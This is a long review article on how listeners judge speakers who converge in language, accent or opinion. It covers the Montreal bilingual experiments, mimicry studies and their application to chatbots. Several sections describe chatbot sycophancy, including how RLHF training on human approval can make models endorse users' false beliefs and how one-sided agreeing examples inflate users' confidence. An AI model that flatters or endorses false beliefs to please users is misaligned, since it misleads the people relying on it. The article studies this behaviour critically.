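# Attributed motives for convergence and the penalty for seeming to ingratiate, in people and in chatbots

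## What convergence is and why its motive matters

People in conversation tend to converge, or become more alike in how they speak, and listeners judge the change partly by the motive they attribute to it. Suppose a visitor to a shop abroad greets the owner haltingly in the local language, although both speak good English. The owner may take this as respect, because the visitor has made an effort. If the visitor then opens a case of samples, the same greeting starts to look like part of a sales pitch. The owner now has a different explanation for the greeting, and that explanation affects how much the owner likes the visitor and perhaps how much of the pitch the owner believes.

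Social psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, when Howard Giles began what is now communication accommodation theory, an account of when and why people adjust to each other and how listeners respond. Separate research on flattery and other ways of winning favour dates from the 1960s. Both are now relevant to chatbots, which pick up their users' wording and often agree with their opinions, partly because of how developers train them.

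### Accommodation, convergence and the pull of similarity

Accommodation means adjusting how one communicates in response to the person one is talking to. Convergence is accommodation that makes a speaker more similar to the listener in language, accent, pace, wording or manner. *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory* (Giles, 2016) contrasts it with divergence, which is moving away from the listener's way of speaking, and with maintenance, which is carrying on as before. Convergence can be partial or complete. Someone who speaks 100 words a minute may speed up to 150, or to 200, when talking to a listener who speaks 200. A speaker can also converge on one feature while diverging on another.

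Much convergence happens without any plan. Giles describes a woman who temporarily could not speak above a whisper and was surprised that people with healthy voices whispered back. Where there is a motive, he distinguishes two kinds. Speakers may want the listener to understand them, or they may want to manage their social distance from the listener, which in convergence usually means winning the listener's approval.

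The expectation that convergence does win approval rests on the similarity-attraction assumption: people like those who resemble them. Giles and his colleagues took it from the psychologist Donn Byrne, whose research dealt mainly with people who shared attitudes, and extended it to people who sound alike. As a first guess it has held up well. Giles lists a long run of studies in which listeners found converging speakers more attractive, more competent or easier to cooperate with. (There are limits. Listeners can find complete convergence patronising, for instance.)

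By itself, though, the assumption does not account for motive. A salesperson who matches a customer's accent sounds as similar to the customer as a friend who does so. Giles grants that convergence can come from "disingenuous" motives, such as a wish to exploit the listener, and cites an observation from Taiwan that salespeople converged towards shoppers more often than the reverse. His current statement of the theory therefore makes the benefits of accommodation depend on the "intentions and motives believed to underlie a speaker's communication".

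The word "believed" matters because an attributed motive is the reason a listener infers for a speaker's behaviour, whether or not it is the real one. The people who whispered back probably didn't intend anything by it, but the woman could have decided that they were being kind or making fun of her.

### Causes, discounting and ingratiation

Attribution is the psychologists' word for explaining behaviour by finding a cause for it. Some causes lie inside the person, such as wishes, beliefs and character, and others lie outside. External pressure is an outside cause, such as a rule or an order, that would have produced the behaviour anyway. If the visitor's employer requires all staff to open conversations in the local language, the owner learns very little about the visitor from the greeting, because an employee who cared nothing for the owner would have said the same thing.

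Discounting means giving less weight to one explanation of a behaviour because another sufficient explanation is present. An owner who learns that a company rule required the visitor's greeting can no longer take it as a sign of respect, though the visitor may still respect them. By the same reasoning, a visitor who sticks to English because of a company rule should attract less blame than one who does so out of disdain. Visible effort, by contrast, earns credit because a person without goodwill would seldom bother. The first tests of these ideas took place in bilingual Montreal in 1973 and 1976.

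Ingratiation is behaviour meant to make a particular person like you, usually for some advantage. According to Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, only the motive separates it from ordinary kindness. Helping a friend study for an exam, for example, is ingratiation if you hope to borrow the friend's car afterwards. Vonk credits the psychologist Edward Jones, who published a book on the subject in 1964, with observing that the aim is typically practical, such as a date, a loan, a raise or a better grade. People therefore tend to ingratiate themselves with those who have more power or status, and observers easily recognise this kind of ingratiation because the speaker plainly depends on the other person.

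Opinion conformity means ingratiating oneself with someone by expressing agreement with their views. It relies on the similarity-attraction assumption. JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, describes it as insincere agreement with a powerful person on important issues, and adds that a careful ingratiator disagrees on minor ones to avoid suspicion.

Speakers get less credit for convergence when listeners attribute it to external pressure or ingratiation, but ingratiation should lower a listener's opinion more. Pressure makes the behaviour uninformative, so the listener's opinion of the speaker should return to roughly where it was before. A wish for favour also gives the listener a reason to discount goodwill, but it reveals something about the speaker as well, often something unwelcome, which could push the listener's opinion below where it started. The ingratiation penalty is the loss of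 liking, trust or credibility when a listener interprets convergence or agreement as ingratiation.

The size of the penalty may depend on whether the person judging the speaker is the target, who receives the agreement or flattery, or an onlooker. According to Vonk, onlookers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, while targets are less suspicious. She also thinks that people often ingratiate themselves without realizing it, so the speaker may be as unaware of it as the target.

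### Matching a style and agreeing with an opinion

The visitor in the shop can become more like the owner by speaking the owner's language or by agreeing with the owner that the blue bowls will outsell the green ones. Unlike matching a style, agreeing with an opinion makes a claim about the world that can be true or false, and the owner may act on it by ordering more blue bowls.

Most accommodation experiments examine convergence in style, while most chatbot studies examine convergence in opinion. Results from one do not automatically apply to the other, because the motive for agreeing with someone also affects whether the agreement is evidence that they are right. Someone who learns that a speaker picked up their accent in order to sell something can no longer take it as a compliment. If the speaker agreed with them for the same reason, they also lose a reason to think their opinion is correct.

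Chatbots do both things. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured style matching in a large collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. The measure takes a feature of language, such as a class of words, and compares two probabilities:

convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the message before it has it) − P(reply has the feature)

A positive score means that a feature appears in replies more often than usual when the other party has just used it. In English, across small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, ChatGPT scored 0.068 towards its users and the users scored 0.035 towards ChatGPT. For common nouns, the scores were 0.442 and 0.141. Some of the noun figure presumably reflects staying on topic, since a reply to a question about contracts will contain the word "contract". The conversations also involved older models,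 GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Even so, ChatGPT converged more than its users did in all eight languages that Blevins examined. A chatbot can score high and still disagree with its user, because it can reject a claim in the user's own vocabulary.

The usual term for convergence in opinion is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user beyond what the facts or good advice support. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) object to counting all agreement as sycophancy, since a chatbot ought to confirm a correct claim and respect a genuine preference. They reserve the word for agreement where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

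### How training on approval can reward agreement

Approval training uses human ratings or preferences to make a model more likely to give responses people approve of. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the most common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts which response people will choose. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In the idealised form of the calculation, a response that had probability p before this training ends up with a probability proportional to p × e^(βr), where r is its score and β is the strength of the training. Higher-scoring responses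 therefore become more likely relative to lower-scoring ones, and if people tend to prefer responses that agree with them, the chatbot will agree more often.

When a user holds a false belief, some of the replies the original model might give endorse the belief and others correct it. Shapira and colleagues prove that a small amount of training makes endorsement more common if the endorsing replies have the higher average score. By the same calculation, this training makes endorsement less common if the correcting replies score higher on average. The shift is small when the original model would almost always have corrected the belief, because there are few endorsing replies for training to promote.

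People seem to prefer agreement less strongly than one might expect, judging by three datasets of human preferences that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined with an AI grader. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. In Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. Where the user made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships, the more agreeable response had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of responses, but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

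Developers train chatbots on human approval, but this does not prove that a chatbot's agreement in a given case is flattery. A user who assumes it is will sometimes disregard a correct confirmation.

### Liking, trust and evidence

The shop owner may like the visitor. The owner may also trust the visitor, and so be ready to rely on what the visitor says about things like delivery dates. And the owner may take the visitor's agreement as evidence that the blue bowls will sell. These three judgements often occur together, but one can occur without the others. People enjoy compliments they do not believe, and it seems possible to distrust a salesperson and still become a little surer of the plan the salesperson praised.

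Studies of convergence differ in which outcomes they measure. Giles notes that most accommodation research has looked at how listeners evaluate the speaker and the conversation, with credibility and compliance as further outcomes. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked people who had discussed policy questions with a chatbot how respectful, trustworthy and satisfying they found it. They also recorded people's opinions and confidence before and after the discussion. Satisfaction ratings alone could not show whether people had become more certain of their opinions.

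Taking agreement as evidence is the least familiar of the three outcomes. Batista and Griffiths (2026) model it in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a perfectly logical reasoner sees a little data, settles on a hypothesis h, tells a chatbot about it and asks for more data. An unbiased chatbot ignores h and draws its next example from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws from the examples expected if h were true. If the reasoner wrongly assumes the chatbot is unbiased, each new example looks like independent support, and confidence in h climbs. But the reasoner chose h from the original data alone, and the later examples add no evidence for it because the chatbot drew them by assuming h. Batista and Griffiths show that the average belief across many such reasoners ends up exactly where it began, even though each reasoner feels increasingly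 sure.

The shop owner asks how blue bowls have sold elsewhere, and the visitor mentions only the towns where they sold out. Every story may be true, but the owner is mistaken in treating them as a fair sample.

The argument requires only that the user be mistaken about where the examples come from, not that the user be vain or prone to wishful thinking. An ideal reasoner who knew how the source chose its examples would therefore stop gaining confidence from them. Only experiments can show whether ordinary users would do the same. The model applies more directly to a chatbot that supplies supporting examples than to one that just says "you're right", although both raise the same worry.

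### What users know

Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, ask whether machines' adjustment to people is "overt and transparent". They contrast systems that adapt to users without their knowledge with systems whose settings users choose, and they connect this difference to suspicion and to people's sense of who is in control. Approval training does not fit neatly into this contrast, because developers describe it openly but users cannot tell from a particular reply how far it shaped that reply. Public knowledge of it has grown, notably after OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

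As users learn that developers train chatbots on human approval, they may like a chatbot less when it agrees with them, trust it less, or give its agreement less weight as evidence, though these responses may not all change together. Research on people gives some reason to expect a penalty, but a chatbot's agreement doesn't fit clearly into either of the categories used for people. Users might see it as ingratiation, because the company wants customers to come back, or equally as something closer to external pressure, because training would have produced the same agreement for anybody. They can draw either conclusion even if the chatbot has no motives of its own, since an attributed motive exists in the mind of the person who infers it.

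A user can also know in general how developers train chatbots without suspecting the reply on the screen. The user is the target of the agreement, and if Vonk is right that targets are less suspicious than onlookers, many users may know about the training but seldom apply that knowledge to their own conversations.

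## The Montreal experiments on effort and outside pressure

### Language choice in Quebec

Most people in Quebec speak French, but in Montreal in the early 1970s English had higher standing and was the language of much of the city's business. Around 1960, Wallace Lambert, a psychologist at the city's McGill University, had shown how much this difference in standing affected people's judgements of each other. He and his colleagues recorded bilingual people reading the same message in English and in French, and asked listeners to rate the personality behind each recording. Because the speakers and message stayed the same, a difference in the ratings pointed to the language. Both English Canadian and French Canadian listeners rated the English recordings more favourably.

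When an English speaker and a French speaker met, each could therefore infer something about how the other saw the relationship from the language they settled on. Giles, Coupland and Coupland (1991), in *Communication, context, and consequence*, recall French Canadian shoppers in the 1970s who used fluent English to ask English-speaking shop assistants for a French-speaking assistant instead. The shoppers converged in language but made it clear that they would rather deal with someone else. Giles, in his 2016 chapter, describes a street experiment that Richard Bourhis published in 1984. A woman stopped bilingual pedestrians in downtown Montreal and asked for directions in English or in French. Nearly half of the English speakers she asked in French answered in English.

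Montreal was also a convenient place to study convergence because speakers could converge by changing language. That change is obvious to listeners, who may not notice when someone speeds up from 100 words a minute to 150. Researchers could therefore assume that the convergence had been noticed and concentrate on how listeners explained it.

### The 1973 experiment

Giles, Taylor and Bourhis (1973), in *Towards a theory of interpersonal accommodation through language*, tested two predictions about how listeners respond to a bilingual speaker from the other language group. The more effort listeners thought the speaker had made to accommodate to them, the more favourably they would judge him and the more effort they would make to accommodate to him in return.

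The researchers divided 80 bilingual English Canadians into four groups and tested each person individually. Each participant heard a recording of a French Canadian man describing a picture and tried to sketch it while listening. The same man made all the recordings, speaking French for one group, a mixture of French and English for another, fluent English for a third, and nonfluent English for the fourth.

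The researchers made sure every listener knew the man could choose his language. Otherwise, someone who heard French might have supposed that he knew no English, and someone who heard English might have supposed that the experimenters had asked for it. Knowing about the choice removed the most obvious outside explanation before anyone rated him, so listeners could treat the language he used as his own decision.

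After sketching, the listeners rated the speaker and his performance. They then recorded a description of a second picture, which the same French Canadian was supposed to draw later. Like him, they could choose which language to use. Their choice gave the researchers a measure of behaviour to compare with the ratings, since people may rate a stranger highly out of politeness, but replying in a second language takes some effort.

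According to the paper's abstract, the ratings and recordings confirmed both predictions. Listeners judged the speaker more favourably when they perceived more effort, and they made more effort for him in return. *Speech accommodation theory* (Giles, Mulac and colleagues, 1987) gives the same summary and adds that the listeners converged by many different means, even in what some would call a "socially sterile laboratory setting". Neither summary includes average scores for the four versions, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It is also unclear from them whether the nonfluent English did better than the fluent English on every rating.

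A small calculation shows why effort should earn credit. Let g be the chance that a speaker is well disposed, as the listener sees it before the speaker has said anything. Let a be the share of well-disposed speakers who would use the listener's language, and b the share of indifferent speakers who would. When the speaker does use it, the chance of goodwill becomes

g × a / (g × a + (1 − g) × b)

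A difficult act separates well-disposed speakers from indifferent ones better than an easy act does. Suppose g is 0.5. If the language comes easily to the speaker, a might be 0.8 and b might be 0.4, since even indifferent people often do what is easy. The chance of goodwill then rises to 0.67. If the language is hard, fewer speakers of either kind will attempt it, but the drop will be larger among the indifferent. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.1, the chance of goodwill rises to 0.86. These numbers are invented, and listeners presumably don't make explicit calculations like this.

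### What else differed between the versions

The researchers controlled which recording people heard, but listeners judged for themselves how much effort the speaker had made. Someone who already liked the speaker for another reason might have credited him with more effort. Perceived effort and liking would then rise together even if effort had not caused the liking.

Listeners may have preferred English to French for reasons other than the speaker's effort. They had a picture to draw, and most of them probably found English easier to follow, so they might have liked the man better in English simply for that reason. Lambert's work also suggests that speaking English improved people's impressions of a speaker in Montreal, whatever he was using it for. Neither explanation would account for a preference for halting English over fluent English, so the nonfluent version is especially useful to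 the argument about effort.

Even that comparison has a rival explanation. Giles cites Preston's (1981) observation that native speakers often distrust foreigners who reach native-like fluency and find them controlling. A French Canadian who speaks halting English makes a friendly gesture but still sounds French Canadian. If English Canadians were uneasy about outsiders who sounded just like them, they could have preferred the halting speaker because he kept some distance, rather than because he made an effort.

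A separate difficulty is that people who had just heard a man struggle in English had a practical reason to reply in French, or at least in slow and simple English, because he had to understand them to draw the next picture. Accommodation theory distinguishes this wish to be understood from the wish to reduce social distance. The wish to be understood can hardly explain the whole result, because people who heard the man speak French had just as good a reason to think French would suit him, and they should have replied in French too if understanding were all that mattered. The data confirmed the prediction that they would accommodate less because he had made less effort for them. But concern for understanding could have added to the accommodation that the nonfluent speaker received.

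Replying in someone's own language is not always friendly. Kathryn Woolard reported in 1989 that Castilian speakers in Catalonia who tried to speak Catalan often received answers in Castilian. The Catalans who answered had converged, but Giles interprets the switch as a way of keeping outsiders from using Catalan. A researcher who recorded only the language of each reply would have counted it as a courtesy. In the 1973 experiment, the ratings and the replies moved in the same direction, which makes a hidden rebuff less likely there.

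A cleaner test would keep the speaker's behaviour the same and change what listeners knew about the reasons for it. Three years later, the Montreal group came closer to this design.

### The 1976 experiment

Simard, Taylor and Giles (1976), in *Attribution Processes and Interpersonal Accommodation in a Bilingual Setting*, set out to show that using another person's language does not always win favour or a matching effort in return. They reversed the roles, so that English Canadians spoke to French Canadian listeners in either French or English. They also varied the background to the choice of language across three conditions. In one, the listeners learned nothing about the speaker's language ability. In another, outside pressure led the speaker to use French or English. In the third, the listeners knew that the speaker could speak French.

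If listeners discount as attribution theory predicts, the same language should mean different things to them in each condition.

| What the listener knows | Likely explanation if the speaker uses French | Likely explanation if the speaker uses English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the speaker's ability | The speaker wanted to, and may have worked at it | The speaker cannot speak French, or does not care to |
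| Outside pressure decided the language | The speaker had to | The speaker had to |
| The speaker can speak French | The speaker chose to | The speaker chose not to |

In the calculation above, a rule that everyone must use the listener's language sets both a and b to 1, so the chance of goodwill stays at 0.5. The same reasoning applies to a speaker who does not converge. With the figures for an easy language, 20% of well-disposed speakers and 60% of indifferent ones would stick to their own language, so a listener who hears this should lower the chance of goodwill to 0.25. If the listener then learns that the speaker was ordered to do so, the chance should return to 0.5. Pressure should therefore reduce both the credit speakers get for converging and the blame they get for not converging.

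According to Giles's 2016 chapter, listeners' judgments depended on the motives they attributed to the speaker, as predicted. They judged convergence more favourably when they attributed it to a wish to break down cultural barriers than when they attributed it to the pressure of the situation. They judged non-convergence less harshly when they attributed it to outside pressure than when they attributed it to ill will. In their abstract, Simard and colleagues conclude only that the original model could not explain every choice of language, and they propose extending it with ideas from attribution theory. Neither account includes a sample size or any scores. The direction of the two findings therefore rests on Giles's later summary, although he also took part in the experiment.

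The three conditions in the abstract do not include a wish to break down barriers. The researchers supplied information about ability and pressure, and listeners seem to have inferred goodwill themselves when nothing else explained the speaker's French. This makes the experiment more lifelike, since people usually learn about motives this way, but it also means that the experimenters controlled outside pressure more directly than goodwill.

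The summary also compares credit under pressure with credit for goodwill, but compares neither with a neutral baseline. Listeners may have given a pressured speaker of French no credit, as the calculation implies, or they may have given a little because hearing one's own language is pleasant whatever the reason. Likewise, the excuse made non-converging speakers less unpopular, but listeners may still not have liked them.

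### How ability changes credit and blame

The two Montreal experiments together help to separate the effects of knowing that a speaker can manage the listener's language. Converging takes a fluent speaker less effort, so by the logic of the 1973 experiment it should earn less credit than a halting attempt. But when a fluent speaker doesn't converge, listeners can no longer put it down to inability, which is the most innocent explanation. An English Canadian who spoke no French was unlikely to offend anyone in Montreal by speaking English, but one who spoke French well might offend people by sticking to English.

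In their textbook chapter *Communication Accommodation Theory*, Giles and Ogay (2007) draw on the 1976 experiment to suggest that listeners consider a speaker's competence in the language, effort, and outside pressures. For example, they say listeners could excuse a speaker for making no adjustment if the speaker lacks the skill to accommodate and has also just lost someone close. They also imagine a professor talking to a French-speaking student. If the professor expects the student to find the language difficult, a failure to converge will seem less objectionable than if it appeared to come from a lack of effort.

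People who do not converge often need an excuse. Giles reports that listeners tend to find divergence, and even speaking the same way as before, insulting, impolite or hostile. Speakers appear to know this and sometimes provide the excuse themselves. *Communication Accommodation Theory: A Look Back and a Look Ahead* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005) describes bilingual people who exaggerate their accent or pretend to search for words, so that the listener blames any breach of manners on their being foreign. This is a kind of divergence, since it makes the speaker sound less like the listener, but its purpose is to protect the relationship. It works only if the listener attributes the awkwardness to a lack of ability, and would presumably backfire if the listener discovered the pretence.

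### Attribution in later statements of the theory

The original model was close to a simple exchange in which a speaker becomes more like the listener, and the listener likes the speaker for it and converges in return. After the Montreal experiments, Giles and his colleagues still treated this as the usual pattern, but said it depended on the motive the listener attributed to the speaker.

Gallois, Ogay and Giles trace how this happened. The theory's account of how speakers talk was still based on the idea that similarity attracts, and later also on research into group identity, which explained why people sometimes want to sound different. Its account of how listeners react came from the attribution theories of the psychologists Fritz Heider and Harold Kelley, including the general rule that intentions earn more credit or blame than circumstances do, which the 1976 result illustrates.

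In the theory's first formal lists of propositions, which appeared in 1982, similarity is no longer enough for listeners to welcome convergence. They welcome it if the speaker ends up at what seems to them the right distance and they see a "positive intent" behind the change. The matching proposition about divergence also covers onlookers' reactions, which the Montreal experiments had not. The person addressed will dislike divergence that seems ill meant, but an onlooker may approve of it if the onlooker belongs to the speaker's group, values that membership and sees the conversation as a meeting between groups. An English Canadian who answered a French question in English could therefore offend the person who asked it and please an English Canadian standing nearby.

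By 1995 the list had grown from six propositions to seventeen, as the theory expanded to cover relations between generations, second-language learning and other topics. Giles later reduced it to seven principles, two of which involve inferred motives. One makes the benefits of accommodation depend on the inferred motive, and the other does the same for the harm of failing to accommodate. Both describe effects that build up over time, whereas each listener in the 1973 experiment heard only a single recording of a stranger. Later experiments on inferred intent tested the role of motives more directly, and Giles and Gardikiotis have since extended the theory to machines, whose effort is harder to judge.

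### Small samples from one place and period

This part of the theory started from little data. The 1973 experiment had 80 listeners, an average of 20 for each version, and all of them heard the same man. Halting English might have sounded charming or tiresome in a different voice. In both experiments, the listeners judged someone from the other language group. Giles cites research showing that people more readily attribute good behaviour to good character when the person belongs to their own group. Speakers might therefore earn credit for effort more easily from their own group, or need it less.

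Both papers predate Bill 101, Quebec's far-reaching language law of 1977. *Towards a Theory of Interpersonal Accommodation through Language* expanded on a talk from April 1972, and Simard and colleagues published their experiment in October 1976. Quebec had already passed a language law in 1974, but Bill 101 made French the normal language of work and closed English public schools to most children from French-speaking and immigrant families. By the reasoning of the 1976 experiment, such a law should change how people interpret a language choice. Before Bill 101, an English Canadian manager who spoke French to an employee had probably chosen to. Afterwards, the employee could suspect that the manager was complying with the law, and the manager might get less credit for speaking French.

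Attitudes to the languages also changed, though not completely. Kircher (2014) studied 147 young Montrealers in 2007 and asked separately about each language's status (its practical usefulness) and solidarity (the attachment people feel to it). French had gained some status since Bill 101, but English still had more. Listeners in a repeat of the Montreal experiments today would therefore have different expectations about who should speak which language.

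Those expectations probably affect how much credit convergence earns. Giles and Ogay describe a widespread norm that people should converge towards whoever speaks the more prestigious language. By using English, the speaker in the 1973 experiment followed that norm, which is itself a mild form of outside pressure. The information that he had a choice may have partly offset that pressure. In the 1976 experiment, English Canadians who spoke French went against the norm, which should have made goodwill a more natural explanation. Giles, Coupland and Coupland cite a comparison of Montreal with Quebec City in which speakers who converged towards a less prestigious minority sometimes won considerable praise, so the credit for the same gesture may differ between the two cities.

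Bourhis, Giles and others found related evidence in Belgium, where they studied Flemish students who also spoke French and English. The students were in a language laboratory to improve their English when a French-speaking Belgian asked them questions, one of them hostile to the Flemish. In the first study he asked it in English. About half the students switched to Flemish in their replies, but only when the investigator had stressed the two groups and the students had known from the start that the man opposed Flemish aims. In a second study he switched to French for the hostile question, and nearly all the students switched to Flemish. The first result suggests that people's beliefs about a speaker's intentions affect their replies even when the speaker sticks to a neutral language. This evidence is less direct than that from the 1976 experiment because a hostile question is an insult as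 well as a clue to motive.

### The motive the experiments left out

The familiar claim is that listeners reward effort and goodwill, give less credit when the speaker was under pressure, and penalise ingratiation. The 1973 experiment supports the part about effort, with the reservations above, and the 1976 experiment the part about pressure. Neither tested the part about ingratiation, because neither gave listeners a speaker who converged to get something out of them. The French Canadian with the picture had little to gain from his listener.

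In his 2016 chapter, Giles mentions convergence meant to exploit the listener, but he describes no experiment that gave listeners reason to infer that motive. Giles and Ogay offer two hypothetical examples, one of a professor who takes a student's convergence for forwardness and one of students who find a professor's casual speech suspicious or condescending.

The omission is a little surprising, because researchers who studied speakers instead of listeners kept finding that people converged towards those with power or money. Giles, Coupland and Coupland report a role-play study by Josiane Hamers in a bilingual industrial setting in Quebec. Foremen converged more towards managers than towards workers, and managers converged more towards higher managers than towards foremen. In Thailand, many tourists made little effort with the local language, while people who depended on tourism for their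 living often became good at the tourists' languages. Giles, Coupland and Coupland conclude from cases like the Thai one that practical goals sometimes explain convergence better than a wish for approval does. A manager might well have explained a foreman's convergence the same way, but these studies recorded only who converged, not what the manager thought of it.

The Montreal researchers also measured a limited set of outcomes. In 1973, listeners rated the speaker and his performance, which comes closest to liking, and their recordings showed whether they would make an effort for him. Researchers gave trust more attention in later surveys about the police in several Asian countries, Guam, Canada and the United States. Giles reports that trust linked people's sense that officers accommodated to them with their willingness to comply. The question of whether agreement counts as evidence did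 not arise in 1973, because the speaker described a picture in the listener's language without agreeing with the listener about anything, so the listener had no opinion to become more or less sure of.

Judging by the calculation, it would probably be a mistake to treat ingratiation as a kind of pressure covered by the 1976 result. A speaker who wants something has a reason to converge even without any goodwill, which raises b, the share of indifferent speakers who would use the listener's language. When b equals a, the listener learns nothing from the gesture, and the chance of goodwill stays at 0.5. It falls below that only if speakers who want something converge more often than well-disposed speakers do. With a at 0.8, it falls only to 0.44 even when b is at its maximum of 1. A larger penalty would require listeners to hold something further against the speaker, such as resentment at an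 attempt to manipulate them. To find out whether they do, researchers had to give people a speaker with something to gain.

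## Experiments on noticed mirroring and inferred intent

### Copying that escapes notice

People also converge in their body movements. If you cross your legs during a conversation, the other person may do the same a few seconds later, often without either of you noticing. Psychologists call this mirroring or mimicry. It can be slight enough to overlook, unlike a change of language, so experimenters can vary how likely people are to notice it.

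In the standard experiment, which Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh reported in 1999, each participant spent fifteen minutes describing photographs with a confederate, a research assistant posing as another participant. The confederate copied the posture and gestures of some participants and sat neutrally with the others. Participants who were copied liked the confederate more and thought the conversation went more smoothly. Later results have been mixed. *Cognitive mechanisms for responding to mimicry from others* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) lists ten studies that measured liking, of which only five found a direct link with copying, and the effects were small. The results for trust were similarly inconsistent.

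Researchers commonly drop participants who notice the copying, as Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee did in *Digital chameleons* (2005). Students in their experiment put on a virtual reality headset and listened to a computer-controlled character, or agent, present an argument. For half the students, the agent repeated their own head movements four seconds later. For the rest, it repeated the previous participant's movements. Students found the copying agent more persuasive and more likeable, although they knew it was a computer. According to Jarrett (2005), who reported on the experiment for the British Psychological Society, eight of the 69 students noticed the copying, and Bailenson and Yee left them out of the analysis. That is nearly a quarter of the students the agent copied. The published result therefore shows a benefit only among students who did not notice the copying.

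### What changes when people notice

Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting digital chameleons*, examined the people whom earlier studies had excluded. Their first experiment was a simplified Turing test in which people had to tell another human from a computer agent using movement in a single dimension. When the agent copied them, they did significantly worse than chance, tending to take it for the human. In the second experiment, an agent copied people's head movements in one of three ways: as a mirror would, in the same direction from the agent's own point of view, or around a different axis, so that a nod might become a shake. People noticed the mirror image most often. Hale and Hamilton report that 80% of participants in the second experiment detected the copying, and that those who did rated the agent as significantly less warm and less trustworthy than the others did.

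The share of participants who report noticing mirroring depends partly on how researchers ask. Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton (2023) point out in *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated* that experimenters have to rely on participants' later reports, which vary with the wording of the question and with what participants think they are supposed to say.

Comparing people who noticed the copying with people who didn't also leaves the size of the penalty unclear. If undetected copying made the agent seem warmer than usual, those who noticed may have found it no colder than usual. To show a penalty, researchers need a third group whom the agent doesn't copy.

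Wessler, Loschelder and colleagues (2024), in *The Too-Much-Mimicry Effect*, included such a group. Their confederate also had something to gain, because participants had to negotiate with the confederate after the two described pictures together. The confederate copied participants strongly, subtly or not at all. In the online experiment, strong copying meant imitating every gesture and facial expression and repeating the participant's last statement word for word. Subtle copying meant imitating about half of the gestures and expressions and repeating one or two key words. The table gives the average ratings out of seven, taken after the last round of offers in the laboratory and after the first counteroffer online.

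| Experiment | Outcome | No copying | Subtle copying | Strong copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 71 people | Liking | 3.38 | 5.17 | 3.99 |
| | Trust | 3.17 | 4.54 | 3.64 |
| Laboratory, 149 people | Liking | 4.87 | 5.57 | 4.72 |
| | Trust | 4.85 | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Online, 180 people | Liking | 5.38 | 5.01 | 4.91 |
| | Trust | 5.24 | 4.95 | 4.80 |

In the laboratory, strong copying did worse than subtle copying but not significantly worse than no copying, so the confederate lost only the benefit of subtle copying. Online, however, strong copying reduced liking and trust below the level for a confederate who copied nobody. A coder who did not know the predictions read participants' written comments and judged that 43 of the 62 people in the strong condition had noticed the copying, as had 32 of the 60 in the subtle condition and two of the 58 whom nobody copied. These last two cases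 suggest that people can perceive convergence that never happened.

The online result is mixed evidence for an ingratiation penalty, although the confederate was bargaining with the participant and so had a possible motive. People in both copying conditions felt more manipulated, at about 3.6 out of seven against 1.75 with no copying. But in the subtle condition, trust fell as awareness of the copying rose (a correlation of −0.39) and hardly varied with the feeling of manipulation (−0.07). In the strong condition it fell with both (−0.28 and −0.37). Some people who noticed subtle copying may have found it odd without thinking that the confederate wanted anything. The links between awareness and either outcome were also weak in the larger laboratory experiment.

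The experiments measured how far the confederate's opening offer pulled participants' counteroffers towards it, which is the closest they came to testing whether people give less weight to what a copying partner tells them. Strong copying weakened that pull in the larger laboratory experiment but made no difference in the other two experiments. An opening offer isn't a statement of fact, though, so this measure is only distantly related to whether people treat agreement as evidence.

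### Being told that the mirroring is deliberate

Noticing that someone is copying you is different from deciding that they mean to do it. Valerie Manusov, a communication researcher, tried to separate these two steps in an experiment published in 1992. Each of her 60 participants had a partner who mirrored their nonverbal behaviour. Manusov led some participants to believe that the mirroring was deliberate and others that it was unintentional, and left the rest to decide for themselves.

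The participants who decided for themselves whether the mirroring was intentional thought that it was, somewhat. Even so, they judged their partners more competent and attractive, and the mirroring more sincere and less exaggerated, than did participants who believed it was intentional. On some measures they were also more favourable than those who believed it was unintentional. People who saw the mirroring as intentional were more likely to take it as a sign that their partner was uninterested in them and unlike them.

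Mockery may be one reason people read copying as a sign of difference. *The “Dark Side” of CAT* (2016), a chapter on failures of accommodation, gives mocking mimicry as an example of speech that becomes more like the listener's while the speaker pulls away socially. Someone who has just learned that a stranger is copying them on purpose could easily suspect mockery.

Manusov's results also suggest that perceived intention does little harm by itself, because the most favourable group saw some intention too. Being told about the mirroring may have partly lowered ratings by turning a vague impression into something to explain. This would account for why the "unintentional" explanation sometimes lowered ratings too.

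Listeners can hold convergence against a speaker only if they notice it, or think they do, but noticing it does not always lead to a penalty. Every listener in Montreal could tell which language the speaker had chosen, and those who saw effort or goodwill behind the choice gave the speaker credit for it. One likely reason is that speaking someone's language helps them, so a considerate motive comes easily to mind, whereas copying their head tilts does not help them, and a person who notices it will struggle to think of a flattering motive.

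Copying can also fail to please even when nobody notices it. Hale and Hamilton describe an experiment in which copying had good effects when the confederate was friendly but not when the confederate stuck to the task. They suggest that copying helps only where people expect it. A penalty based on motive is different, because the listener needs something to attribute a motive to.

### From behaviour to motive to evaluation

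Accommodation researchers have measured inferred motives more directly, but mainly for speech that listeners find poorly adjusted to them. Listeners may feel that a speaker adjusts too little (underaccommodation), as when an explanation is full of jargon they don't know, or too much (overaccommodation), as when someone talks loudly, slowly and simply to a healthy older person. Both terms describe the listener's perception, so either can apply to a speaker who is trying hard to be considerate.

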